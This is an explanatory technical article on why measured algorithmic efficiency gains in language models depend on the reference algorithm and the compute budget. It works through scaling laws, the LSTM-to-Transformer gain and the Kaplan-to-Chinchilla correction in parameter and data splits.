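# Why measured algorithmic efficiency gains in language models depend on the reference algorithm and the compute scale

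## What an algorithmic efficiency gain measures

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall, over time, in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Developers can improve a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, by using more computation to train it or by finding a better way to train it. To separate these two sources of improvement, researchers who study the pace of AI usually measure a better method by how much more computation the old method would have needed to perform as well.

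Algorithmic efficiency gains are usually reported as a single yearly rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes a proposed international agreement on AI that puts the fall at a factor of three each year. In a February 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses at a factor of ten, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, counting better data and later stages of training. Limited data explains some of that spread, but the size of a gain also depends on the comparison used to measure it. The same new method can give as much improvement as 10 times the compute in one comparison and 1,000 times in another, even when both are measured without error.

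### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard approximation for language models, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The six comes from two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The same compute could have trained a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. The compute-optimal split between model size and text gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

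Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token of a test text. The error for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 5.4 corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 220, and a loss of 3.7 to about 1 in 40. No model reaches zero loss, because text can't be fully predicted from what precedes it. The part that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss, E.

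Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins reported in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls with training compute along a power law. With the irreducible part written out, the scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A sets the height of the curve and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study revised in November 2026, fitted such a curve to small language models of a current design and got E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. Put those numbers in and the loss is about 5.37 at 10^15 FLOP, 4.70 at 10^16 and 4.16 at 10^17. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve drops and gradually flattens towards 1.9. Subtract 1.9 from every loss, put both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the curve becomes a straight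 line with a slope of −0.093. Each tenfold increase in compute leaves 81% of the remaining reducible loss.

Much of the difficulty with efficiency figures comes from how small that exponent is. Halving the reducible loss on this curve takes about 1,700 times more compute, and a method that lowers the reducible loss by only 5% is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much compute. Small errors in measuring loss therefore cause large errors in the estimated efficiency gain.

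The straight line holds only over a limited range of scales. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) places it between a plateau at small scale, where a model does little better than guessing, and the floor at large scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. The floor, E, is uncertain, and Gundlach and colleagues list fitted values from 1.68 to 2.01 in earlier work. They treat E as a property of the text, the same for every model trained on it, which lets them compare two training methods by comparing two straight lines.

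### The AlexNet measurement and the compute-equivalent gain

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did much to establish the practice of expressing better methods as saved compute. Its target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time on the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown trained later image classifiers, mostly from public re-implementations, and counted the operations each needed to first match that score. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much compute. Over seven years, this means the required compute halved every 16 months.

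Hernandez and Brown acknowledged how much their 44-fold gain depended on their choices. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes over its data but came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, about a third smaller, with no change to EfficientNet. More recently, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

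Three years after the AlexNet study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) named this quantity the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The paper used it to measure, on a common scale, techniques that developers add to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. Suppose a model trained without the technique on compute C, with the budget split optimally, reaches one score, and a model trained with the technique on the same compute reaches a better one. If C′ is the estimated compute that the plain method would need to reach the better score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the plain method would need five times the compute to match the improved model.

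Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's experiments and often got only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. Davidson and colleagues knew that some techniques help large models more than small ones, but they didn't measure this effect because they calculated each gain only at the scale of the original experiment.

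### Parallel and non-parallel curves

Gundlach and colleagues study that effect by separating the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) into a function and a multiplier. They use "algorithm" to mean everything about training except the amount of compute, including the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts its parameters, and the balance between parameters and data. The CEG function from an older algorithm to a newer one is a function f such that the older one with compute C and the newer one with compute C/f(C) perform equally well, for every C at which the comparison makes sense. A CEG multiplier is the value of f at a single compute budget, so it compares two models rather than two algorithms across all scales.

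For two scaling laws with the same E, a line of algebra gives the function. Write A₁ and α₁ for the reference algorithm and A₂ and α₂ for the newer one, set the two losses equal, and solve:

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so f is constant. The two lines are parallel on logarithmic axes, and the gain is scale-invariant because the same multiplier applies at every compute budget. When the newer method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain is scale-dependent, with f growing without limit as C increases.

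To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the irreducible loss is 2 and the reference algorithm has an exponent of 0.05 and a loss of 6 at 10^16 FLOP. Method P has the same exponent and reaches every loss with a tenth of the reference's compute. Method Q is no better than the reference at 10^16 FLOP but has an exponent of 0.10.

| Target loss | Reference needs (FLOP) | P needs (FLOP) | Multiplier of P | Q needs (FLOP) | Multiplier of Q |
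|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 10^16 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 1 |
| 5.2 | 10^18 | 10^17 | 10 | 10^17 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 10^20 | 10^19 | 10 | 10^18 | 100 |
| 4.0 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 10 | 10^19 | 1,000 |

Both methods show an efficiency gain of 10 against a reference run of 10^18 FLOP, so a researcher who tested them only at that scale would rate them as equal. For reference runs below 10^16 FLOP, Q is less efficient than the method it replaces. For example, it needs 10^15 FLOP to match a reference run of 10^14 FLOP.

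If a field adopts Q once and invents nothing afterwards, but its compute budgets keep growing, comparing its newest models with the old reference will show a 10-fold gain, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. This looks like a steady stream of discoveries. Forethought interprets the history of language models partly as the growing value of a few old changes that observers have mistaken for new ones.

Experiments have to establish whether real curves are parallel, but many published estimates assume that they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a capability score as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In its main estimate, progress can raise the line but not change its slope, and an appendix notes that a change in slope would make the gain depend on scale. In his essay, Ho acknowledges a similar limitation in the much-cited estimate, which he co-authored, that the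 compute required for language models halves about every eight months. That estimate treats progress as a function of time alone. Gundlach and colleagues find that the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, has a different exponent from the LSTM, which it displaced.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference algorithm. It is the amount of compute the reference algorithm would need to match the run's performance. A run of 10^20 FLOP with method P performs as well as a reference run of 10^21 FLOP, so the method P run has an effective compute of 10^21 FLOP.

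Hernandez and Brown used this idea to estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs by the 25-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They called this the more speculative part of their work and thought 25 was probably too low. The 25 comes from networks that used little compute to match a 2012 target, whereas the 300,000 describes the largest runs of 2018. The product is therefore sound only if the efficiency gain is the same at both scales, which the AlexNet measurement could not establish. For method Q, multiplying a run of 10^19 FLOP by the gain of 10 measured in a smaller test gives an effective compute of 10^20 FLOP, but the run actually matches a reference run of 10^22 FLOP.

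Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economists' terms. In the conventional model, capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T (this A is not the constant in the scaling law). Analysts then estimate A from the growth in capability that compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity. If gains depend on scale, the model has the wrong form, and the estimate of A includes some of the effect of T. They offer a deliberately extreme alternative, in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 5, raising A from 3 to 5 lifts capability from 15 to 25, but raising A from 5 to 50 has no further effect unless T also increases.

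### Compared with what, and at what budget?

Those are the two questions to put to any published gain, and the cases in the following sections each answer them differently.

The measured gain from a technique can depend on which models are used as the reference. Davidson and colleagues used PaLM, a family of Google models, to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. The estimate was more than 9 on many tests, but some of the PaLM models had been trained on too little text for their size. When they repeated the estimate with another family of models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, and the method gave no meaningful answer on the eighth. They attributed the drop partly to less mathematical tests and partly to better-trained models. Because an inefficient reference inflates the measured gain, their definition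 requires compute-optimal training for both of the models being compared.

A harder performance target takes a larger training run, so choosing a target also sets the amount of compute. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of ImageNet classifiers (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022), the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For a target of 88%, it halved every 0.7 months. Most of that difference arises above 84%, where the halving time was still 5.4 months. Hernandez and Brown had found almost no change when they tried a harder target, with a halving time of 17 months against 16 for the easier one. The choice of target can therefore make little difference over a wide range and then suddenly matter a great deal, typically near the highest performance that older methods can reach.

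If the reference algorithm cannot reach the target performance with any amount of compute, there is no multiplier to report. VGG-11, a 2014 image network, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so its multiplier on those targets was below 1. But VGG-11 ended up more accurate, and no amount of further training would have brought AlexNet to the targets that only VGG-11 attained. Gundlach and colleagues leave the CEG function undefined in such cases. If both algorithms follow pure power laws with the same loss floor, the multiplier is always defined, but it can be too large to test. In the invented example, the reference algorithm would need about 10^28 FLOP to bring its loss down to 3, a million times what Q would need, and nobody could check that by experiment. Hernandez and Brown advised readers who meet such astronomical ratios to look at the whole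 scaling curve instead.

A stated compute budget is still ambiguous, because it may belong to either side of the comparison. Davidson and colleagues fix the compute of the improved model and ask how much the plain one would need to match it. Gundlach and colleagues, in their formal definition, fix the compute of the older algorithm and ask how little the newer one would need. The two conventions agree when the curves are parallel, but they differ for method Q, whose gain "at 10^18 FLOP" is 10 if the reference algorithm uses that compute and 100 if Q does.

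## From LSTM to Transformer: a gain that grows with compute

The Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design, as the standard network for language models. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 and attributed 72% of the total, on a logarithmic scale, to this change. It is also their main example of a gain that depends on scale. In their smallest comparison, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to match the Transformer. When they extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets, it needs hundreds or thousands of times as much.

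### How the two networks read text

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. The memory is a list of numbers, c. At each token, the network computes some new content, z, and a "forget gate", f, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. In the variant that Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, take as their starting point, the memory after token t is

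c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) · z_t

where the multiplication applies to each entry separately. If a gate value is near 1, the old entry survives. If it is near 0, new content replaces it. A second gate sets how much of the memory the network uses to predict the next token.

Instead of keeping a running summary, a Transformer uses an attention mechanism. For each token, this mechanism computes a weight for every earlier token in the context (the text available to the model), then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. A small network processes the result, and the model repeats both steps in each layer. The drawback is that the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, while an LSTM does the same amount of work for every token.

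Direct access to earlier tokens matters most in long texts. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same data with a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. *M²RNN* (2026) attributes the LSTM's weakness in language modelling largely to its small memory. Doubling that memory quadruples the parameters that connect its entries, because the number of connections among d entries grows as d².

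Parallel training, the other common explanation, helps to explain how developers could train very large Transformers, but not why loss should fall faster per FLOP. The whole training text is known in advance, so a Transformer can process all its positions at once. An LSTM can't start on one token until it has finished the one before, so a chip built to do thousands of operations at once sits partly idle. Danieli and colleagues consider this a key reason why developers adopted the Transformer so quickly. But parallel training shortens training time without reducing the number of operations, and the compute-equivalent gain is calculated from FLOP, not time.

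### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on C4, a public collection of web text, with the same tokenizer and validation procedure. Varying the networks' width gave Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) depends on model size and design, so they tried eight rates at each of 11 widths in short runs and fitted a separate rule for choosing the rate for each design. The main runs used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio in their other experiments, so that no run would stop before reaching the best loss for its compute.

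For the LSTM and each of two Transformers, they took the lowest loss these runs reached at each budget from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law. The "Modern" Transformer has components that are standard today, while the "Retro" one reverts four of them to approximate the 2017 design. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Network | Coefficient A | Exponent α | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
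|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000× |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700× |

The LSTM has the smallest coefficient, so it would be the best of the three at a tiny budget. Its line crosses the Modern Transformer's at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit. The Modern Transformer is ahead throughout the fitted range, and its lead grows with compute.

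Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3) and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. Both figures come from the fitted lines, but individual training curves give 5.9 for the first. The second is for a lower loss than the LSTMs appear to have reached. The largest LSTM took about 10^17 FLOP to train, by the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, and the fitted reducible loss at that compute is 2.9. Reaching 2.5 would take about eight times more compute.

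For the larger compute budgets of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold. They compare this with earlier estimates of 60-fold from Ho and colleagues and 20- to 50-fold from Sanderson and colleagues at around 10^19 FLOP. The rough agreement gives some support for the size of the gain at that scale, but a comparison at one scale can't test how fast the gain grows with compute.

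Several features of the experiment, including the depth of the LSTMs, could have affected the slope. Every LSTM had a single layer, while the largest Transformer had 16. Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which had a higher loss at every scale and a smaller exponent. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found that LSTMs for speech worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. That rule gives one or two layers for the widths in Gundlach's experiment, which went up to 384, but 16 layers at a width of 4,096. An LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP would therefore have more than one layer under this rule, and a family that grew deeper as it grew wider might follow a different line.

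The models are also so small that the vocabulary table, which has an entry for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens, takes up a large share of their parameters. In the widest LSTM, the table accounts for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving just over one million for the recurrent network. In the widest Transformer, it accounts for 12.9 million of 29 million. Most of the extra compute in the larger LSTMs therefore went into the table, and the exponent of 0.067 partly reflects the benefit of widening it. It is an open question how well this exponent applies to models with billions of parameters.

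Text length could have biased the result in either direction. The training sequences had only 128 tokens, an eighth of the context that Kaplan and colleagues used. Since LSTMs fall behind on later tokens, longer sequences would probably have widened the gap. However, the LSTM's training, unlike the Transformer's, traced each error back through at most 32 tokens, a setting taken from a 2017 recipe by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom. This may have limited what the LSTM learned to remember.

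The comparison also depends on how well each model was tuned. The Transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in a separate study. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs to compare with their LSTM exponent, and they accept that extensive searches at every size might improve it. If better settings lowered the LSTM's reducible loss by 5% at every budget, its exponent would stay the same, but the compute it needs to match a given Transformer would fall by more than half. An improvement that grew with model size would also change the exponent.

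### Whose budget stays fixed?

With the LSTM as the reference algorithm (subscript 1) and the Transformer as the newer one (subscript 2), the CEG function gives the gain for a given LSTM budget, and it grows as C₁^(1 − α₁/α₂). To find the gain for a given Transformer budget, set the two reducible losses equal again and solve for the LSTM's compute instead:

C₁/C₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) · C₂^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

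The gain from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer grows as the LSTM's compute budget to the power of about 0.28, or equivalently as the Transformer's budget to the power of about 0.39. A tenfold larger budget thus multiplies the gain by 1.9 if it is the LSTM's and by 2.4 if it is the Transformer's.

The figures in the next table are calculated from the published fits, whose exponents are rounded to three decimal places. The last row uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023.

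| Fixed budget (FLOP) | Modern, LSTM's budget fixed | Modern, Transformer's budget fixed | Retro, LSTM's budget fixed | Retro, Transformer's budget fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 14 | 37 | 13 | 29 |
| 10^19 | 49 | 220 | 40 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 365 | 3,600 | 230 | 1,400 |

On the same two curves and at the same stated budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain of the Modern Transformer is either 365 or 3,600, depending on whether we repeat an old run with the new method or build today's model with the old one. An LSTM trained with that budget would reach a loss of about 3.21, which the Modern Transformer would reach with 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 365 times less. A Modern Transformer trained with the same budget would reach a loss of about 2.66, and an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, or 3,600 times as much.

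Stating the loss at which the two networks match removes the ambiguity. The gain is proportional to R^(−(1/α₁ − 1/α₂)), where R is the reducible loss. For these fits the exponent is −4.2, so each halving of R makes the gain about 18 times larger. The gain is 365 at a loss of 3.21 and 3,600 at a loss of 2.66, whichever budget one starts from.

The published result also depends on which budget is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 1,309 to scale-dependent changes at the 2023 budget. This combines a factor of 352 for replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer that splits its compute badly between parameters and data, and a factor of 3.7 for correcting the split. The end point is a Retro Transformer with a good split, so the matching entries in the table are 230 and 1,400. Their figure is close to 1,400, and rounding in the published exponents could easily explain the difference,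 so it is a gain with the Transformer's budget fixed. Under the convention in their formal definition, the same fits give about 230.

Using an LSTM as the reference also inflates every later improvement measured against it. In a direct comparison at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Modern Transformer is ahead of the other Transformer by a factor of about 2. Measured by the LSTM compute needed to match each one, the same improvement is a factor of 2.6 (3,600 against 1,400). The factor is larger because the LSTM's curve is so flat that even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of extra compute.

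All the entries in the last row are extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude from lines fitted to runs of around 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity tests, the total gain for 2012 to 2023 also changes substantially in both directions. They make a stronger case that the gain grows with compute than for any particular value at 2023 compute budgets.

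### Does architecture change the exponent?

Before Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiment, several studies had found that better architectures lower the curve without making it steeper. In the best known, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) trained word-prediction models on between 0.1% and 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, a standard text collection. They compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which are considerably different in structure. Loss fell with the amount of data at almost the same rate in all three, with exponents within 1% of 0.0656, although the four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the others.

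This result is weaker evidence against Gundlach and colleagues' claim than it seems. All three networks were recurrent, so the result doesn't compare LSTMs with Transformers. The exponent also describes how loss falls with data, and two networks can share that exponent but differ in how loss falls with compute. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data for the two-layer LSTMs and as the 0.78 power for the four-layer ones. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, loss falls with compute at exponents of about 0.039 and 0.037. That difference is small, and a plot of loss against data would not show it.

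Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to testing the Transformer. They trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences. One model was entirely a Transformer, and another used a Transformer to encode the source sentence and an LSTM to generate the translation. The same data exponent fitted both, so a developer could make up for the weaker architecture with a fixed multiple of the data, however low the target loss. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that if the exponents differed, the multiple would keep growing as the loss fell, which is the pattern Gundlach and colleagues report for compute.

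The horizontal axis here is also data, and the hybrid kept attention for half of the task. In a footnote, Bansal and colleagues said they didn't know whether their finding would hold for very different classes of architecture. Kaplan and colleagues did compare pure LSTMs with pure Transformers, but they plotted loss against the number of parameters, so their comparison doesn't give a compute exponent for the LSTM either.

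Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon, measured loss against compute for both the LSTM and the Transformer. They trained each network on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next stretch of sound. The compute exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, so doubling the compute removed 10.9% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 12.7% of the Transformer's. Both curves approached the same irreducible loss, which supports the assumption that irreducible loss is a property of the data. Small LSTMs did better than small Transformers, but the trends favoured the Transformer as the models grew.

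This speech result is the closest precedent for the result on text, although the difference is smaller. When the gain is calculated for a given Transformer budget, the speech exponents imply that it grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4 in the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues. The evidence for a common exponent comes from plots against the amount of data and from networks that share much of their design. When researchers plotted an LSTM and a Transformer against compute, the Transformer's curve was steeper in both speech and text.

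*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), a position paper, adds a theoretical argument that architecture shouldn't change the exponent at which loss falls with compute. It divides the reducible loss into three parts. The first is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of the way the softmax function turns a model's scores into probabilities. The second is inversely proportional to the network's width, because a model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions. The third is inversely proportional to depth, because layers with similar functions average out one another's errors. If a developer balances training time, width and depth well, the reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of 1/6, and changes to the architecture or the data affect only the coefficients.

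Liu and Gore tested this on three families of Transformers and found a good fit. They didn't test recurrent networks, and they allow for other "universality classes" with different exponents, so an LSTM with its own exponent wouldn't refute their theory. The theory is a bigger problem for the extrapolation, because its exponent of 1/6 (about 0.167) is far above the Modern Transformer's 0.093. Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, so the small runs may not yet have reached their final slope. Gundlach and colleagues note that the Chinchilla study, which used much larger models and different data, found an exponent of 0.154.

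In Liu and Gore's formula, the part of the loss that comes from limited depth doesn't shrink unless the number of layers grows. If something similar holds for LSTMs, the loss of one-layer LSTMs would level off above the irreducible loss, and the power law fitted to the small runs would understate how far they fall behind at large budgets. A deeper LSTM might do much better, so extrapolating from the small runs would be unreliable in either case.

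More recent experiments suggest that recurrent networks in general can scale well. Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, trained LSTM-like networks in parallel. Their method treats the memory states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations, guesses them all, and then corrects the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough in their tests, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than processing the text in order. It does more arithmetic than the sequential method, so the gain is again in time, not FLOP. To keep the extra work manageable, they simplified the connections between memory entries.

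With this method they trained modified LSTMs with seven billion parameters, which reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) comparable to that of similarly sized Transformers. If the trend lines of Gundlach and colleagues are extended to 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would have a perplexity 1.7 to 1.8 times that of a Modern Transformer trained with the same compute. A comparison at one model size can't establish a scaling exponent, and the modified networks differ from the LSTMs of the 2010s. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LSTM-like networks must fall far behind at scale.

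The most thorough comparison is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), by Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, who include Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM. The xLSTM they studied stores its memory as a matrix instead of a list and has a simpler update rule that allows parallel training. They trained 672 models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, with budgets of up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 22 tokens per parameter, the compute exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. They fitted these curves without subtracting an irreducible loss, so the exponents are comparable with each other but not with 0.067 and 0.093. The Transformer's exponent was 0.001 to 0.003 higher at all five ratios of tokens to parameters for which they report both.

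Such a small difference would change the gain only slowly. At the budgets Beck and colleagues tested, which spanned almost five orders of magnitude, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer for the same compute. This is partly because the xLSTM's advantage grew with sequence length, and the main runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, 64 times longer than those of Gundlach and colleagues. Beck and colleagues also counted the full compute used by attention, which the approximation C ≈ 6ND leaves out. With this newer recurrent network as the reference algorithm, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is below 1.

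## From Kaplan to Chinchilla: a correction that matters only in large runs

Dividing a compute budget differently between parameters and training tokens can improve efficiency even if the architecture stays the same. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling N on a fixed budget means halving D. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for the best split in 2020, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The two rules give nearly the same split for a run of 10^19 FLOP but very different model sizes for a run of 10^24, so the value of the correction depends on the size of the run.

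### Two rules for splitting a budget

Kaplan and colleagues found that large models learn more from each token than small ones. They concluded that developers should train very large models and stop well before the loss levels off. In their rule, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text.

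In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. They traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and fitted a formula to the final losses. The three estimates of the exponent relating the best number of parameters to compute were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

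DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing compute differently between parameters and text. A cleaner test at 10^21 FLOP compared a model of 2.80 billion parameters, close to the new rule's recommendation, with one of 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's. The smaller model had the lower loss, but by the fitted formula its advantage was equivalent to using only about 1.2 times as much compute.

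### Why the 2020 estimate was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings (the vocabulary table, which can hold most of a small model's parameters) out of their parameter counts. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) took the Chinchilla formula as true and calculated the exponent Kaplan's team would have found with their way of counting and their range of model sizes, which ended at 1.5 billion parameters. They got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants used. They also trained five models with fewer than five million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

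In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2020 experiment and corrected its problems one at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.71 when they counted the compute used by the model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's method had ignored this layer, which accounts for about 90% of the compute in the smallest models and 10% in the largest.

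The next correction was to the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's team used 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than some small models should ideally have trained in total. Matching the warmup to model size brought the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way the learning rate falls later in training, but correcting that only moved the exponent to 0.57. When Porian and colleagues instead tuned the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size, they got 0.50.

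Kaplan's team had already adjusted for batch size by calculation, which lowered their estimate from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the optimizer but kept the other two mistakes, in the last layer and the warmup, so those two can account for the published rule. Both distort small runs much more than large ones, and Kaplan's team extrapolated from small runs.

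### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula, M(C), for the compute-equivalent gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with the best split. They start from Hoffmann's fitted formula for the loss and treat it as exact:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. They then write Kaplan's rule as N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27. Substituting these into the loss formula gives the reducible loss of a developer who follows Kaplan:

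R(C) = 28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756

With the best split, the two terms shrink at the same rate and the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154). Reaching a reducible loss of R then takes 5.4 × 10^19 / R^6.5 FLOP. The gain is the compute spent under Kaplan's rule divided by this amount:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · R(C)^6.5

At 10^22 FLOP, for example, the two terms of R are 0.100 and 0.442, which add up to 0.54. The best split reaches the same loss with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is 3.4-fold.

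| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Best split under the formula | Gain M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
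| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4.0 trillion tokens | 18 |

The gap first closes and then widens because Kaplan's rule makes models too small at low compute and too large at high compute. It gives about 560 tokens per parameter at 10^16 FLOP, 23 at 10^19 and 0.12 at 10^24. It matches the best split near 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

The part of the curve where the gain shrinks is less certain than the part where it grows. The formula treats Kaplan's parameter counts as totals, but they exclude embeddings. Converting both parameters and compute to totals with Pearce and Song's formula cuts the gain at 10^16 FLOP from 2.6 to about 1.4. The smallest budget at which Hoffmann's team compared model sizes was also hundreds of times larger than this.

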